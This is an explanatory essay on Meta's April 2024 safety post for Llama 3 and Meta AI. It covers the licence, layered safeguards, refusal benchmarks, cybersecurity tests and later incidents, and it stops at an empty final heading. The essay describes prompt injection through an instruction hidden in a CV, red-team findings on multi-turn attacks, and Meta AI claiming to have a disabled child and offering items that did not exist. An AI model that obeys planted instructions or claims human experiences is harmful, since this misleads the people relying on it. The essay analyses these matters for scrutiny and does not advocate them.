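# Meta's April 2024 post "Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3"

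## What Meta released on 18 April 2024, and what came before it

"Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3" is a post by Meta (2024), the company behind Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta published it on 18 April, the day it released its Llama 3 language models for download and launched a new version of Meta AI, its free chat assistant, built on them. In the post, Meta explains what it did to make the models and the assistant safe. It wrote mainly for people who use the assistant in Meta's apps and for software developers who build their own products on the downloaded models.

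The post opens with three takeaways: Meta took "responsible steps" before the launch to make people's experiences safer and more enjoyable, it supports developers with tools and resources for building with Llama 3, and it works with partners around the world on industry standards. The post gives no measured rate of harmful answers or of wrongly refused requests, so readers who want figures need the documents released alongside it. The launch announcement, *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024), covers what the models can do and how Meta trained them. The model card, a developer's published description of a model, its tests and its limits, contains the benchmark scores and is on the same download page as the full licence. Meta also released a new edition of its handbook for developers, the *Responsible Use Guide* (2024).

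### Weights, and why a download is final

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and everything the model can do afterwards depends on them. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence. Meta calls such models "open source", but others dispute the term.

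Meta released Llama 3 in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. A pretrained model is trained only to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It will continue a passage, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or refuse requests. An instruction-tuned model is a pretrained model trained further on example requests with good answers and on human ratings of its replies. Most of the safety training happens at this later stage. Meta says in the guide that it applied its "considerable safety mitigations" to the fine-tuned versions, and it advises anyone who starts from a pretrained version to do such tuning themselves.

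When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers, and users send text and get text back. The company can watch for abuse, add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. Meta loses that control over copies people download. It can publish a safer version later, but the old copies will still work. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what it produces, unless they send that text to Meta or publish it.

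The licence lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. But to enforce this, Meta first has to learn of the breach and find the person, and nothing in the weights helps it do either. The number of copies makes this harder. The Hugging Face page for the smaller pretrained model alone showed about 1.5 million downloads in a single later month.

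### From the first Llama to the UK summit

In late February 2023, Meta announced the first Llama and offered the weights on request to approved researchers and government organisations. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and use it as they wished, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*. Meta responded that it would not give up its open research practices.

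Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time for commercial use as well. It also published the first edition of the handbook, the *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), which already contains most of the reasoning in the April 2024 post. Meta argued in the guide that protections belong at several layers, because some risks are easier to handle in the finished product than earlier, in the model. Early measures can even backfire, because a model may fail to recognise harmful material and handle it properly if a company filters too much harmful text out of the training data.

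The April 2024 edition keeps this structure but changes some of the wording. Meta renamed two of the four stages of product development, from "fine-tune for product" and "address input- and output-level risks" to "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment". It also added a passage on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, a topic of debate after developers complained that Llama 2 refused harmless requests. Meta had written in 2023 that developers "will similarly need to ensure" that their products are safe, and changed this in 2024 to say that they "will have more power to ensure" it. Both editions leave developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own products, but the later one presents that responsibility more as a benefit.

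In September 2023 Meta brought its own assistant and other AI features to its apps, and it explained the precautions in a post and a longer report. The report, Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, compares a model to a car engine: a manufacturer still has to add the frame, the wheels, the brakes and the seatbelts. Meta described itself as "acting in the role of a developer", a car maker that happens to build its own engines, and went through five steps:

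1. develop the model;
2. choose a use;
3. fine-tune for safety;
4. filter what goes in and what comes out;
5. tell users what they are dealing with and let them report problems.

The April post describes Meta AI much as Meta's September documents did, sometimes in the same words. Both the post and *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly*, the shorter of the September documents, open with the promise of "safer and more enjoyable experiences". The post also repeats, unchanged, a sentence from the September report about language models that Meta built to catch safety violations. It does not cover the parental supervision tools that Meta described in September for teenagers who use its AI features, or the training that leads its AIs to suggest local organisations in response to certain queries about suicide or eating disorders.

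The last of the earlier documents was Meta's reply to the UK government, which asked leading companies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including testing, the security of weights and the monitoring of misuse. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collects the replies of seven companies, including Meta. In its submission, Meta (2023) said that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It promised to guard the weights of unreleased frontier models as core intellectual property. It also wrote that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". Meta made a similar reservation in April 2024, when it said that safety tests would guide how and whether it releases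 models. The submission's whole entry on monitoring for misuse after release is "See response above", which refers to an answer about feedback tools and channels for reporting problems.

Outside reviewers Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues marked the submission down for this in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They scored six companies on 42 government-recommended practices, with up to two points for each. Meta came last with 48%, and Anthropic came first with 82%. Meta lost most of its points on the security of weights and the prevention of misuse, and much of that loss follows directly from releasing weights at all. In text the reviewers quote, the government acknowledges that open access to low-risk models may improve safety through public scrutiny. It adds that a company offering a model through a hosted interface can see how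 people use it and can still update it or roll it back.

*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also put Meta last. One of its two reviewers, Matthew Gray, summed up Meta's submission as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points." The other, Nate Soares, wants an indefinite halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI and would have failed every company. Given MIRI's strict standards, the low ranking from the larger panel, which scored against the government's list, is more informative.

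### The release and its licence

On 18 April, Meta released the weights of two models, one with 8 billion weights ("8B") and one with 70 billion ("70B"), each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. The models accept text and produce text and code. Meta trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, seven times as many as for Llama 2. It intended them for use in English. Pretraining the two models took a combined 7.7 million hours of processor time on specialised chips. A large part of their appeal is that users can download them without paying for that training.

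The largest model, with more than 400 billion weights, was still in training. Meta released it that July with the paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta also supplied tools to use with the models. Llama Guard 2 is a separate model that checks prompts and answers against a list of unwanted content, Code Shield filters out insecure code, and CyberSecEval 2 is a set of cybersecurity tests.

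The licence grants free use worldwide, including commercial use, and lets people modify the models and pass them on. In return, they must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". If they use Llama 3 to make another AI model and distribute it, that model's name must begin with "Llama 3". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A company that passes that number later does not need one. Nobody may use Llama 3 or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta relaxed that ban with the next version, Llama 3.1, on condition that the new model carries the Llama name.

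Users also accept an Acceptable Use Policy, which bars crimes such as terrorism, child exploitation and writing malware. It also bars uses that risk death or injury, including military work, weapons and illegal drugs, as well as deception, including passing off the model's output as human. Some of the prohibitions extend well beyond crime. In Meta's own example, an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage a city's power grid, because the grid is critical infrastructure. Meta supplies the models "as is", and users assume the risks of using them.

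### The name "open source"

Because of these conditions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has objected to Meta's use of the term since Llama 2. Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, Meta's licence breaks the first rule by limiting use by very large companies and the second by listing forbidden uses. The organisation disputed only the label, not Meta's right to set such limits. It argues against restricting uses because nobody can know in advance which ones will turn out to be valuable, and gives the example of Linux, which ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence didn't prevent it.

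In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which also requires developers to give details of their training data. Meta disagreed with it. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying "There is no single open source AI definition" and reports Meta's argument that older definitions do not cover the complexities of current models. That is a fair point about training data, which has no real counterpart in ordinary software, but it does not answer the Initiative's original complaint. The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* says the new definition is not needed to judge Llama 3, because the licence already fails the old one by restricting who may use the model and for what.

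Meta has since become less insistent that Llama is open source. It called Llama 4 "open weight", according to an April 2025 Euronews report that the Open Source Initiative lists among its press mentions. In a 2026 copy of its FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying they come under "a bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no.

### What the provider can do, and what the developer must

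The April post is based on the idea, which Meta credits to its Llama 2 release, that some safety measures work only if the company that makes the model applies them, and others only if the developer of the product does. Model-level protection, such as a learned tendency to decline requests for help with a crime, is trained into the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. System-level protection is added around the model. It includes filters on prompts and answers and buttons for reporting bad replies, which work only where the operator of the product runs them.

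The split makes sense because Meta cannot know what people will build. Its guide gives the example of a user asking how a Ponzi scheme works in a product that prohibits help with scams. Refusing would be more cautious, but a full explanation would be more helpful. The better choice depends on the product and its audience. Meta therefore warns in the model card that its models are not meant to suit every developer's safety needs "out-of-the-box", and in the launch announcement it recommends filtering all inputs and outputs. For Meta AI, the company fills both roles, so it can apply both kinds of protection itself. The guide's successor for Llama 4 keeps the system-level approach. Meta presents it on the *Responsible Use Guide* web page under the new name "Developer Use Guide".

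The scheme works as long as the developer wants a safe product. Meta recommends the filters, but the licence does not require them, and a person who wants harmful output can leave them off. Only the model-level protection then remains, and the same person can retrain the weights that contain it. In the guide, Meta presents it as an advantage that fine-tuning for a specific task takes "only limited data and resources". In the post, Meta calls safe deployment "a shared responsibility of everyone in the ecosystem" but does not discuss what happens when someone refuses that responsibility.

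## How Meta said it made Llama 3 safe, and what the tests showed

### The training data

Meta's post starts with the training data, under the heading "Addressing risks in training". Most of the steps listed there made the model more capable. The data contained four times as much code as Llama 2's, and over 5% of the data was in more than 30 languages other than English. Meta used Llama 2 to help build classifiers (programs that sort text) that picked out high-quality writing for the new model. It also added synthetic data, which is text produced by a model, for coding, reasoning and long documents. Meta says the variety helps the models recognise nuances. That may well help them judge a risky request, but Meta cites no test of this.

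Only one item is clearly about preventing harm. Meta put the data through its usual privacy reviews and left out certain sources known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. Meta does not name the sources, say how much it removed, or mention removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. If Meta left such material in, that may have been deliberate, since its 2023 guide had warned against too much filtering.

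A model that repeats its training text word for word can expose private information. For a paper released alongside the 405B model in July 2024, Meta gave the pretrained models the beginnings of training passages and counted how often they reproduced the continuation exactly. For English sequences of 50 tokens, the 8B model did so 0.26% of the time and the 70B model 0.60%, compared with 0.20% and 0.47% for Llama 2 models of similar size. Meta calls these rates "roughly on par" with Llama 2's. The test covered training text in general, so it does not show how often the models repeat personal details.

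### Testing and tuning

During and after training, Meta ran automated and manual tests in risk areas including weapons, cyber attacks and child exploitation. In an automated test, a program gives the model a fixed list of prompts, and a second program, often another language model, grades the replies. In red teaming, people try to make the model produce harmful or unexpected output and change their approach as they go. Red teaming is better at finding failures nobody had thought of, while a fixed list is better for measuring whether a new version has improved.

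Meta then used two kinds of training to address the weaknesses it found. In supervised fine-tuning, it trained the model on risky prompts paired with safe and helpful answers, which makes the model more likely to answer similar prompts that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's own answers, for example by choosing the better and safer of two, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Meta then repeated the tests and worked on the risks that remained.

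The procedure is sensible, but the post gives readers almost no way to judge how well it worked. Meta does not say how many people tested the model, how many prompts they used, or how often the model failed before and after tuning. It also does not give a failure rate above which it would have held the model back. Without such a threshold, testing and tuning end when the developer decides that the model is good enough. In the model card, Meta says that the fine-tuning data included over 10 million human-annotated examples and no Meta user data, but not how many of the examples concerned safety.

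The July paper gives more detail on the red team, which included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning and the content of particular countries. The team found that long conversations led to more harmful answers than single prompts. Several kinds of attack kept working on successive versions of the model, especially when combined.

### Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones

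Developers had complained that Llama 2 refused innocent requests. Meta illustrates the problem with two nearly identical questions: "How do I kill a computer program?", which the model should answer, and "How do I kill my neighbor?", which it should not. A model trained on many refusals of violent requests may learn too broad a rule and refuse both. Meta calls this a benign refusal, though the more common term is false refusal. To reduce such refusals, it added training examples in which the right response depends on small differences in wording. It says that this made Llama 3 "significantly less likely" than Llama 2 to refuse falsely. The model card repeats the claim and mentions internal benchmarks, but neither it nor the post gives a figure.

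Checking the claim takes two rates, because a model could avoid all false refusals by answering everything:

- violation rate = harmful prompts answered against policy ÷ all harmful prompts
- false refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts

Lowering the violation rate can raise the false refusal rate. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. The model in effect gives each prompt a danger score from 0 to 10 and refuses anything that scores 7 or more. It refuses 80 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones, so its violation rate is 20% and its false refusal rate is 5%. To reduce violations, the developer lowers the cutoff to 4. The model now refuses 96 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones, so the violation rate falls to 4% but the false refusal rate rises to 30%.

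Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the scores so that the question about the computer program scores low and the one about the neighbour scores high. With its claim about small differences in wording, Meta is claiming to have improved the scores in this way.

In July, Meta described how it pursued both goals. For each language or capability, it built a test of more than 4,000 prompts, some harmful and some "borderline", meaning harmless but similar to harmful ones. An example of a borderline prompt is a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta also trained the models on borderline prompts paired with helpful answers. It found that smaller models needed a larger share of safety examples and were worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones.

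The published results are mainly for the 405B model. On its own, it had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more harmless prompts. Adding Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, cut its violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled its refusals of harmless prompts. Meta did not name the competitors, and it acknowledged that outsiders cannot reproduce the figures because the tests are internal.

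### Does Llama 3 refuse less than Llama 2?

The most useful outside comparison is *OR-Bench*, by University of California researchers (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). They used a language model to write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones on similar subjects. They used votes from three other models to check whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. The full set has 80,000 prompts, and a hard set has about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. The researchers also added 600 "toxic" prompts that a model should refuse.

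| Model | Harmless prompts refused, full set | Harmless prompts refused, hard set | Toxic prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5% | 87.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.9% | 91.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 69.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% | 21.3% |

These results support Meta's claim that Llama 3 is "significantly less likely" than Llama 2 to refuse harmless prompts. On the full set, Llama 3 70B refused about a sixth as many harmless prompts as Llama 2 70B, and the smallest Llama 3 model refused less than half as many as its predecessor. The hard set overstates how often the models refuse harmless prompts in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that models had already refused, including Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B was also one of the three judges, which may have helped it a little but probably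 doesn't explain gaps this large.

Meta did not mention that Llama 3 also answered more toxic prompts. The last column shows that Llama 2 answered almost none of them, while Llama 3 70B answered about one in five. Cui and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 refused fewer harmless prompts but answered more toxic ones, as some versions of GPT-3.5 had done. In the terms of the invented example, Meta seems to have moved the cutoff, though it may also have changed the scores. Across all 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

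The 21.3% figure counts any attempt at an answer, however poor, to prompts that were not written to Meta's policy, so it is not a violation rate in Meta's sense. The rate varied widely by topic: it was 56% for sexual prompts and 4% for prompts about illegal activity. On AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, the same model answered only 3.3%.

The next release looks more like a real improvement in telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 405B answered 21.0% of toxic prompts, about the same as April's 70B model, but refused only 6.0% of the hard harmless ones. Some of the improvement may come from the model's size, given what Meta found about smaller models.

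Llama 3 also does better than Llama 2 on *XSTest* (2023), an earlier set of handwritten prompts, 250 of them safe. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with Meta's original standing instructions and 14% without them. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all the safe prompts properly.

A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the prompts used. In *FalseReject* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts taken from OR-Bench and 48.1% of those in a new, harder set. Comparing two models on the same prompts is therefore more informative than either model's score alone. The trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering unsafe ones also persisted after the 2024 releases covered here. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Llama 3.3 refused only 5.4% of 340 safe prompts, but also only 83.75% of the unsafe ones.

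### What the model card adds on severe risks

Meta gives more detail on weapons, cyber attacks and child safety in the model card than in the post. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, it tested the model's answers repeatedly during training and brought in outside experts for an uplift test, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The baseline was a web search, which makes sense because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can find online. Meta does not report the result, the number of participants or the size of the effect that would have worried it, so readers can only infer that the result did not stop the release.

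The entry on child safety describes expert red teaming and also gives no result. On cyber security, Meta does report that in its tests Llama 3 was about as safe as other models that code equally well, or safer. This is only a comparison, so it would hold even if Llama 3 often helped attackers, as long as the other models did too.

The card also says that testing was in English. In July, Meta reported that safety training in English does not readily carry over to other languages. The card says the model is not intended for use in other languages unless a developer tunes it for them, but nothing in the downloaded weights prevents a user from typing in French or Hindi.

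### The cybersecurity tests

The evidence for the cyber claim is in a paper that Meta's researchers released on the same day. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, describe a set of tests in five areas:

- whether a model writes insecure code when asked for ordinary programs;
- whether it helps with requests to carry out cyber attacks;
- whether it can exploit flaws in small test programs;
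- whether it will misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets it run programs;
- whether outside text can make it break its developer's instructions.

Llama 3 did best on the second test, which measured how often models complied with requests for help with cyberattacks. A language model judged whether each answer helped the attacker. On average, models complied with 28% of these requests, down from 52% in the first edition of the tests in December 2023. The Llama 3 family refused most often among the models tested, which included Code Llama, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The researchers also added harmless security questions to measure false refusals. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while Code Llama 70B refused 70%.

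Every model did badly in the last area, prompt injection. An attacker might, for example, hide an instruction in a CV so that a model asked to assess it writes a favourable review. Bhatt and colleagues tried 15 general techniques and report that between 26% and 41% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. They call the problem unsolved and tell developers not to rely on a model to follow its instructions when someone is trying to subvert them. The range is approximate, since elsewhere in the paper they give averages of "17.1% and above" and a range of 13% to 47%.

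Llama 3 70B was among the better models at exploiting flaws, along with GPT-4 and Code Llama 70B, but none did well. Most models scored zero on the tests that involved attacking a database. In the code-interpreter test, the models complied with 35% of malicious requests on average.

Meta extended the tests in July. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that prompt injection succeeded 22% of the time against the 405B model and 19% against the 8B model. As coding assistants, the 405B model and GPT-4 Turbo both produced insecure code in roughly a third of the tests, the 405B model slightly more often. Wan and colleagues also write that the 405B model produced malicious code in 1% of the interpreter tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.4% given in Meta's main July paper.

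These results are all for 2024 models, tested mostly with single prompts. People can get much better results by building on a model. Wan and colleagues cite work by Google researchers who improved scores on CyberSecEval 2 by up to 20 times by giving models extra tools and letting them work in several steps. A low score on the plain test is therefore weak evidence about what a determined user could do with downloaded weights.

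*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code, including the CyberSecEval family. None came with a standard statistic for how far different graders agree on what counts as a refusal. The collections also differ so much in size, subject and grading that their refusal rates cannot be compared with one another. CyberSecEval can still help rank models tested in the same way, but it cannot establish that a given refusal rate is safe.

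### The uplift studies of July 2024

Meta published its first detailed uplift results three months after the post, and they mainly concern the 405B model. The cyber study involved 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but not that expertise. Each had an hour to attempt a simulated attack with ordinary internet access, then an hour to attempt a different one of similar difficulty with both internet access and Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of each attack people completed and how long they took.

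The study found no statistically significant benefit from using the model. Wan and colleagues report that novices completed 22% more phases with the model and saved about nine minutes per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer. Results varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect. Everyone used the model in the second session, so practice may have made it look more useful than it was, but some participants were short of time in that session, which would have made it look less useful. The study makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one for novices remains possible.

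In the chemical and biological weapons test, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields, while some had a degree of training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams could also use Llama 3 with web search, a tool for running calculations and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, using a structured procedure to reduce bias and disagreement.

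The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better. This was also true when the researchers looked separately at the 405B model and the July version of the 70B model, or at chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons, and considered this when deciding whether to release the 405B weights.

The study's design is much stronger than anything Meta described in April, because people attempted a whole task and the model had useful tools. Meta says it checked in advance that it had enough participants, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large a benefit the study might have missed. Meta also does not say whether the teams used a version of Llama 3 that could refuse their requests. In its phishing tests, Meta used a version without safety tuning so that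 refusals would not hide what the model could do. The same precaution matters in a weapons study, because people who download the weights can remove that tuning.

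## The protections around Meta AI, and how they held up

Meta built its assistant on the same Llama 3 models it released for download, so its account of Meta AI is also a worked example for other developers. Meta says in the post that it followed the main steps of its Responsible Use Guide, which are largely those it had described for the assistant in September 2023.

### One request, three protections

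In the post's example, someone asks Meta AI how to steal money from a boss. A classifier checks the prompt first and should flag it as a request for help with a crime. The prompt then goes to the tuned model, which Meta trained to reply that it can't provide guidance on breaking the law. Another filter checks the reply before the user sees it. If the model had started to explain how to fake invoices, this filter would be the last chance to stop the answer.

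Meta does not explain what happens between the first two stages, such as whether the classifier's alert changes what the model receives. In the guide, Meta says developers can block a prompt or return a prewritten reply. To check answers, they can use a list of banned phrases, which is simple but also catches innocent uses, such as sexual terms in a medical answer. A classifier that judges meaning works better but is harder to build.

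One reason to use several layers is that together they let through fewer harmful requests than any one of them alone. Suppose each of the three lets through one harmful request in ten. If their failures were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three. The real figure would be higher because the failures overlap, since wording that disguises a request from the first filter may also mislead the model.

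### Tuning and testing the assistant

Meta tuned the assistant for safety and helpfulness with reward models, programs that score answers in place of a human rater. People sent prompts to the assistant and sorted its replies according to Meta's guidelines. Meta then used the replies it liked in further training, which rewarded the model for producing similar ones. Safety and helpfulness conflict, as they did in the tuning of Llama 3 itself, and Meta does not say how it balanced them. It also did not publish the guidelines with the post, although both the training and the filters depended on them.

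The post describes one guideline, on political and social issues. If someone asks about a debated policy, Meta AI should summarise the relevant points of view and not offer a single opinion. If they ask about only one side, it should generally answer that question. For example, someone who asks whether to raise the minimum wage should get arguments for and against, unless they ask only for the case in favour. Somebody still has to decide which views are relevant and which questions are open. Meta warns that the assistant may not always respond as intended, but gives no figure for how often it does.

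Meta also had internal and external experts red-team the assistant, and it tested how the assistant behaved in feeds, chats and search. It then ran adversarial tests on the whole system, some automated and some reviewed by people. Testing the whole system is right, since a harmful answer that a filter stops never reaches the user. The post mentions "key safety metrics" but gives no scores.

### The tools for other developers

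Meta gave other developers the guide and two safety programs, all optional. The guide offers "best practices and considerations", and the post describes the programs as tools that developers "can use".

The first program, Llama Guard 2, is a version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained to classify text. The developer gives it a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and it returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has separate templates for checking the user's message and the model's answer, and developers can rewrite the categories. The default list covers 11 of the 13 hazards in a scheme from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Meta left out elections and defamation because judging them requires up-to-date facts.

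Meta's card for Llama Guard 2, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, gives the share of unsafe answers that the program missed in each category:

| Category | Examples | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | terrorism, murder, assault | 4.2% |
| Privacy | sensitive personal information | 5.7% |
| Non-violent crimes | fraud, theft, hacking | 8.2% |
| Intellectual property | violating others' rights | 9.9% |
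| Hate | demeaning people for their race or religion | 19.0% |
| Specialised advice | medical, legal or financial advice | 19.2% |
| Sexual content | erotica | 22.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 26.3% |
| Child exploitation | sexual abuse of children | 26.7% |
| Sex-related crimes | trafficking, sexual assault | 27.5% |
| Self-harm | suicide, disordered eating | 27.7% |

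Advice on stealing from a boss would fall under non-violent crimes, where the program missed about one unsafe answer in twelve. In four of the most serious categories, it missed more than a quarter, but its false alarm rate was 0.2% or less. The program estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, and Meta's tests used a cutoff of 0.5. A developer worried about these four categories could probably use a lower cutoff to catch more unsafe answers without causing many false alarms.

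Overall, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 4% of safe texts and had an F1 score of 0.915. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 0.796 on the same test, with a false alarm rate of 15.1%. The comparison favours Llama Guard 2 because Meta used the same categories to write the test and train the program. Llama Guard 2's F1 score was 0.736 on BeaverTails, an outside dataset with a lower threshold for calling something unsafe. Training on that dataset raised the score to 0.852, but also raised the false alarm rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, had a higher F1 score and a lower false alarm rate in Meta's tests, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

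The other program, Code Shield, looks for insecure code in a model's output using static analysis, which examines code without running it. According to PyPI's *CodeShield*, it covers seven programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. A quick scan looks for suspicious patterns, and only code that it flags gets a slower check. The developer decides whether to block the code or show a warning. Meta says in the post that Code Shield had already stopped tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions from its internal coding model that year. Meta does not say how many insecure suggestions got through. Code Shield is now part of LlamaFirewall, a larger set of protections, according to Meta's *CodeShield*.

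### What Meta promised to tell users

Meta says it tells people they are dealing with an AI so that they can choose whether to continue. Notices in the apps warn that answers may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Users can look up how the assistant works and how Meta uses the data they share with it. They can also rate an answer as good or bad, and Meta reviews the ratings against its guidelines and uses the results in further training.

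Meta said that it puts visible marks on photorealistic images generated by Meta AI. It also said that from May 2024 it would add "Made with AI" labels to video, audio and images that people post, either when it detected standard technical indicators or when the person posting disclosed that they had used AI. In September, Meta said in *Connect 2024* (2024) that pictures from its Imagine feature also carried invisible watermarks and identifying data inside the file.

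### April 2024: a comment in a parents' group

Meta AI's first public embarrassment came in the week of the launch, when a parent in a New York City Facebook group asked about school programmes for a "2e" child, one who is both gifted and disabled. The top-ranked comment, from Meta AI, began "I have a child who is also 2e" and went on to praise a particular school, according to *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* by 404 Media, which verified the post. When members objected, the chatbot posted an apology that included the words "I don't have experiences or children".

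An Associated Press report carried by Newsday describes a second case, in a forum near Boston for giving away unwanted things. Exactly an hour after someone asked for certain items, Meta AI offered a "gently used" camera and an air conditioner, neither of which existed. According to Facebook's help page, the assistant joined a group conversation if someone invited it or if a question went unanswered for an hour. Group administrators could switch it off. Meta responded that the technology was new and might not always return the response the company intended.

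The comment to the parents appeared under the name Meta AI, so Meta technically kept its promise of disclosure, but the text implied that a human had written it. Meta's own guide tells developers to "neither claim nor imply that an AI agent is human". A filter for dangerous content would hardly have helped, since an invented child fits none of Llama Guard 2's categories. The more basic mistake was to have a program answer questions about personal experience, and Meta's testing across its apps should have caught it. The parents' case came to light before the official launch on 18 April, so an earlier version of the assistant may have written the comment.

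### July 2024: "Made with AI" becomes "AI info"

Within weeks, photographers found the new "Made with AI" label on real photographs they had only retouched. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. The indicators Meta relied on recorded the use of an AI tool, but the label described the whole picture as made with AI.

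Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could click for more information. In a case study summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta explained that the new wording covers content made or edited with AI. This removed the false claim but made the label less informative, because a retouched photograph and an entirely invented one now carry the same label. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) criticised the change for still seeming to punish photographers who use Photoshop.

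Missing labels turned out to be the more serious problem. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings in Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views, and Meta did not review it even though six users reported it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled in March 2026 that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. According to the Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, videos got even the ordinary label only when the poster disclosed the use of AI or someone escalated the case to a Meta policy team. The Board called this "neither robust nor comprehensive enough". It was also concerned by reports that Meta properly labelled only part of the output of its own AI tools. Meta had promised both detection and disclosure in the post, but for video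 it seems to have delivered mainly disclosure.

### July 2024: the shooting at Trump's rally

After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally on 13 July 2024, Meta AI would not discuss the shooting with some users and gave others answers denying that it had happened. Some social media users accused Meta of hiding information, as Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

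Joel Kaplan (2024), then a vice president for policy at Meta, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the model's training data predated the shooting and that false accounts were circulating online. Meta had therefore programmed the assistant to give a generic reply that it could not provide information. It later updated the answers, and Kaplan admitted that "we should have done this sooner". The assistant still gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, which he attributed to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. He denied that bias played any part.

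His account is plausible, because a model's training cannot cover events that happened after it ended. The block was the kind of fixed reply that Meta's guide warns can make a product worse for users. It stopped Meta AI from answering reasonable questions for too long, and some false answers still got through. The post had warned of inaccurate answers, so the errors broke no specific promise. They also do not test the viewpoint rule, because whether a shooting took place is not a debated policy.

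### From August 2025: the rules on minors

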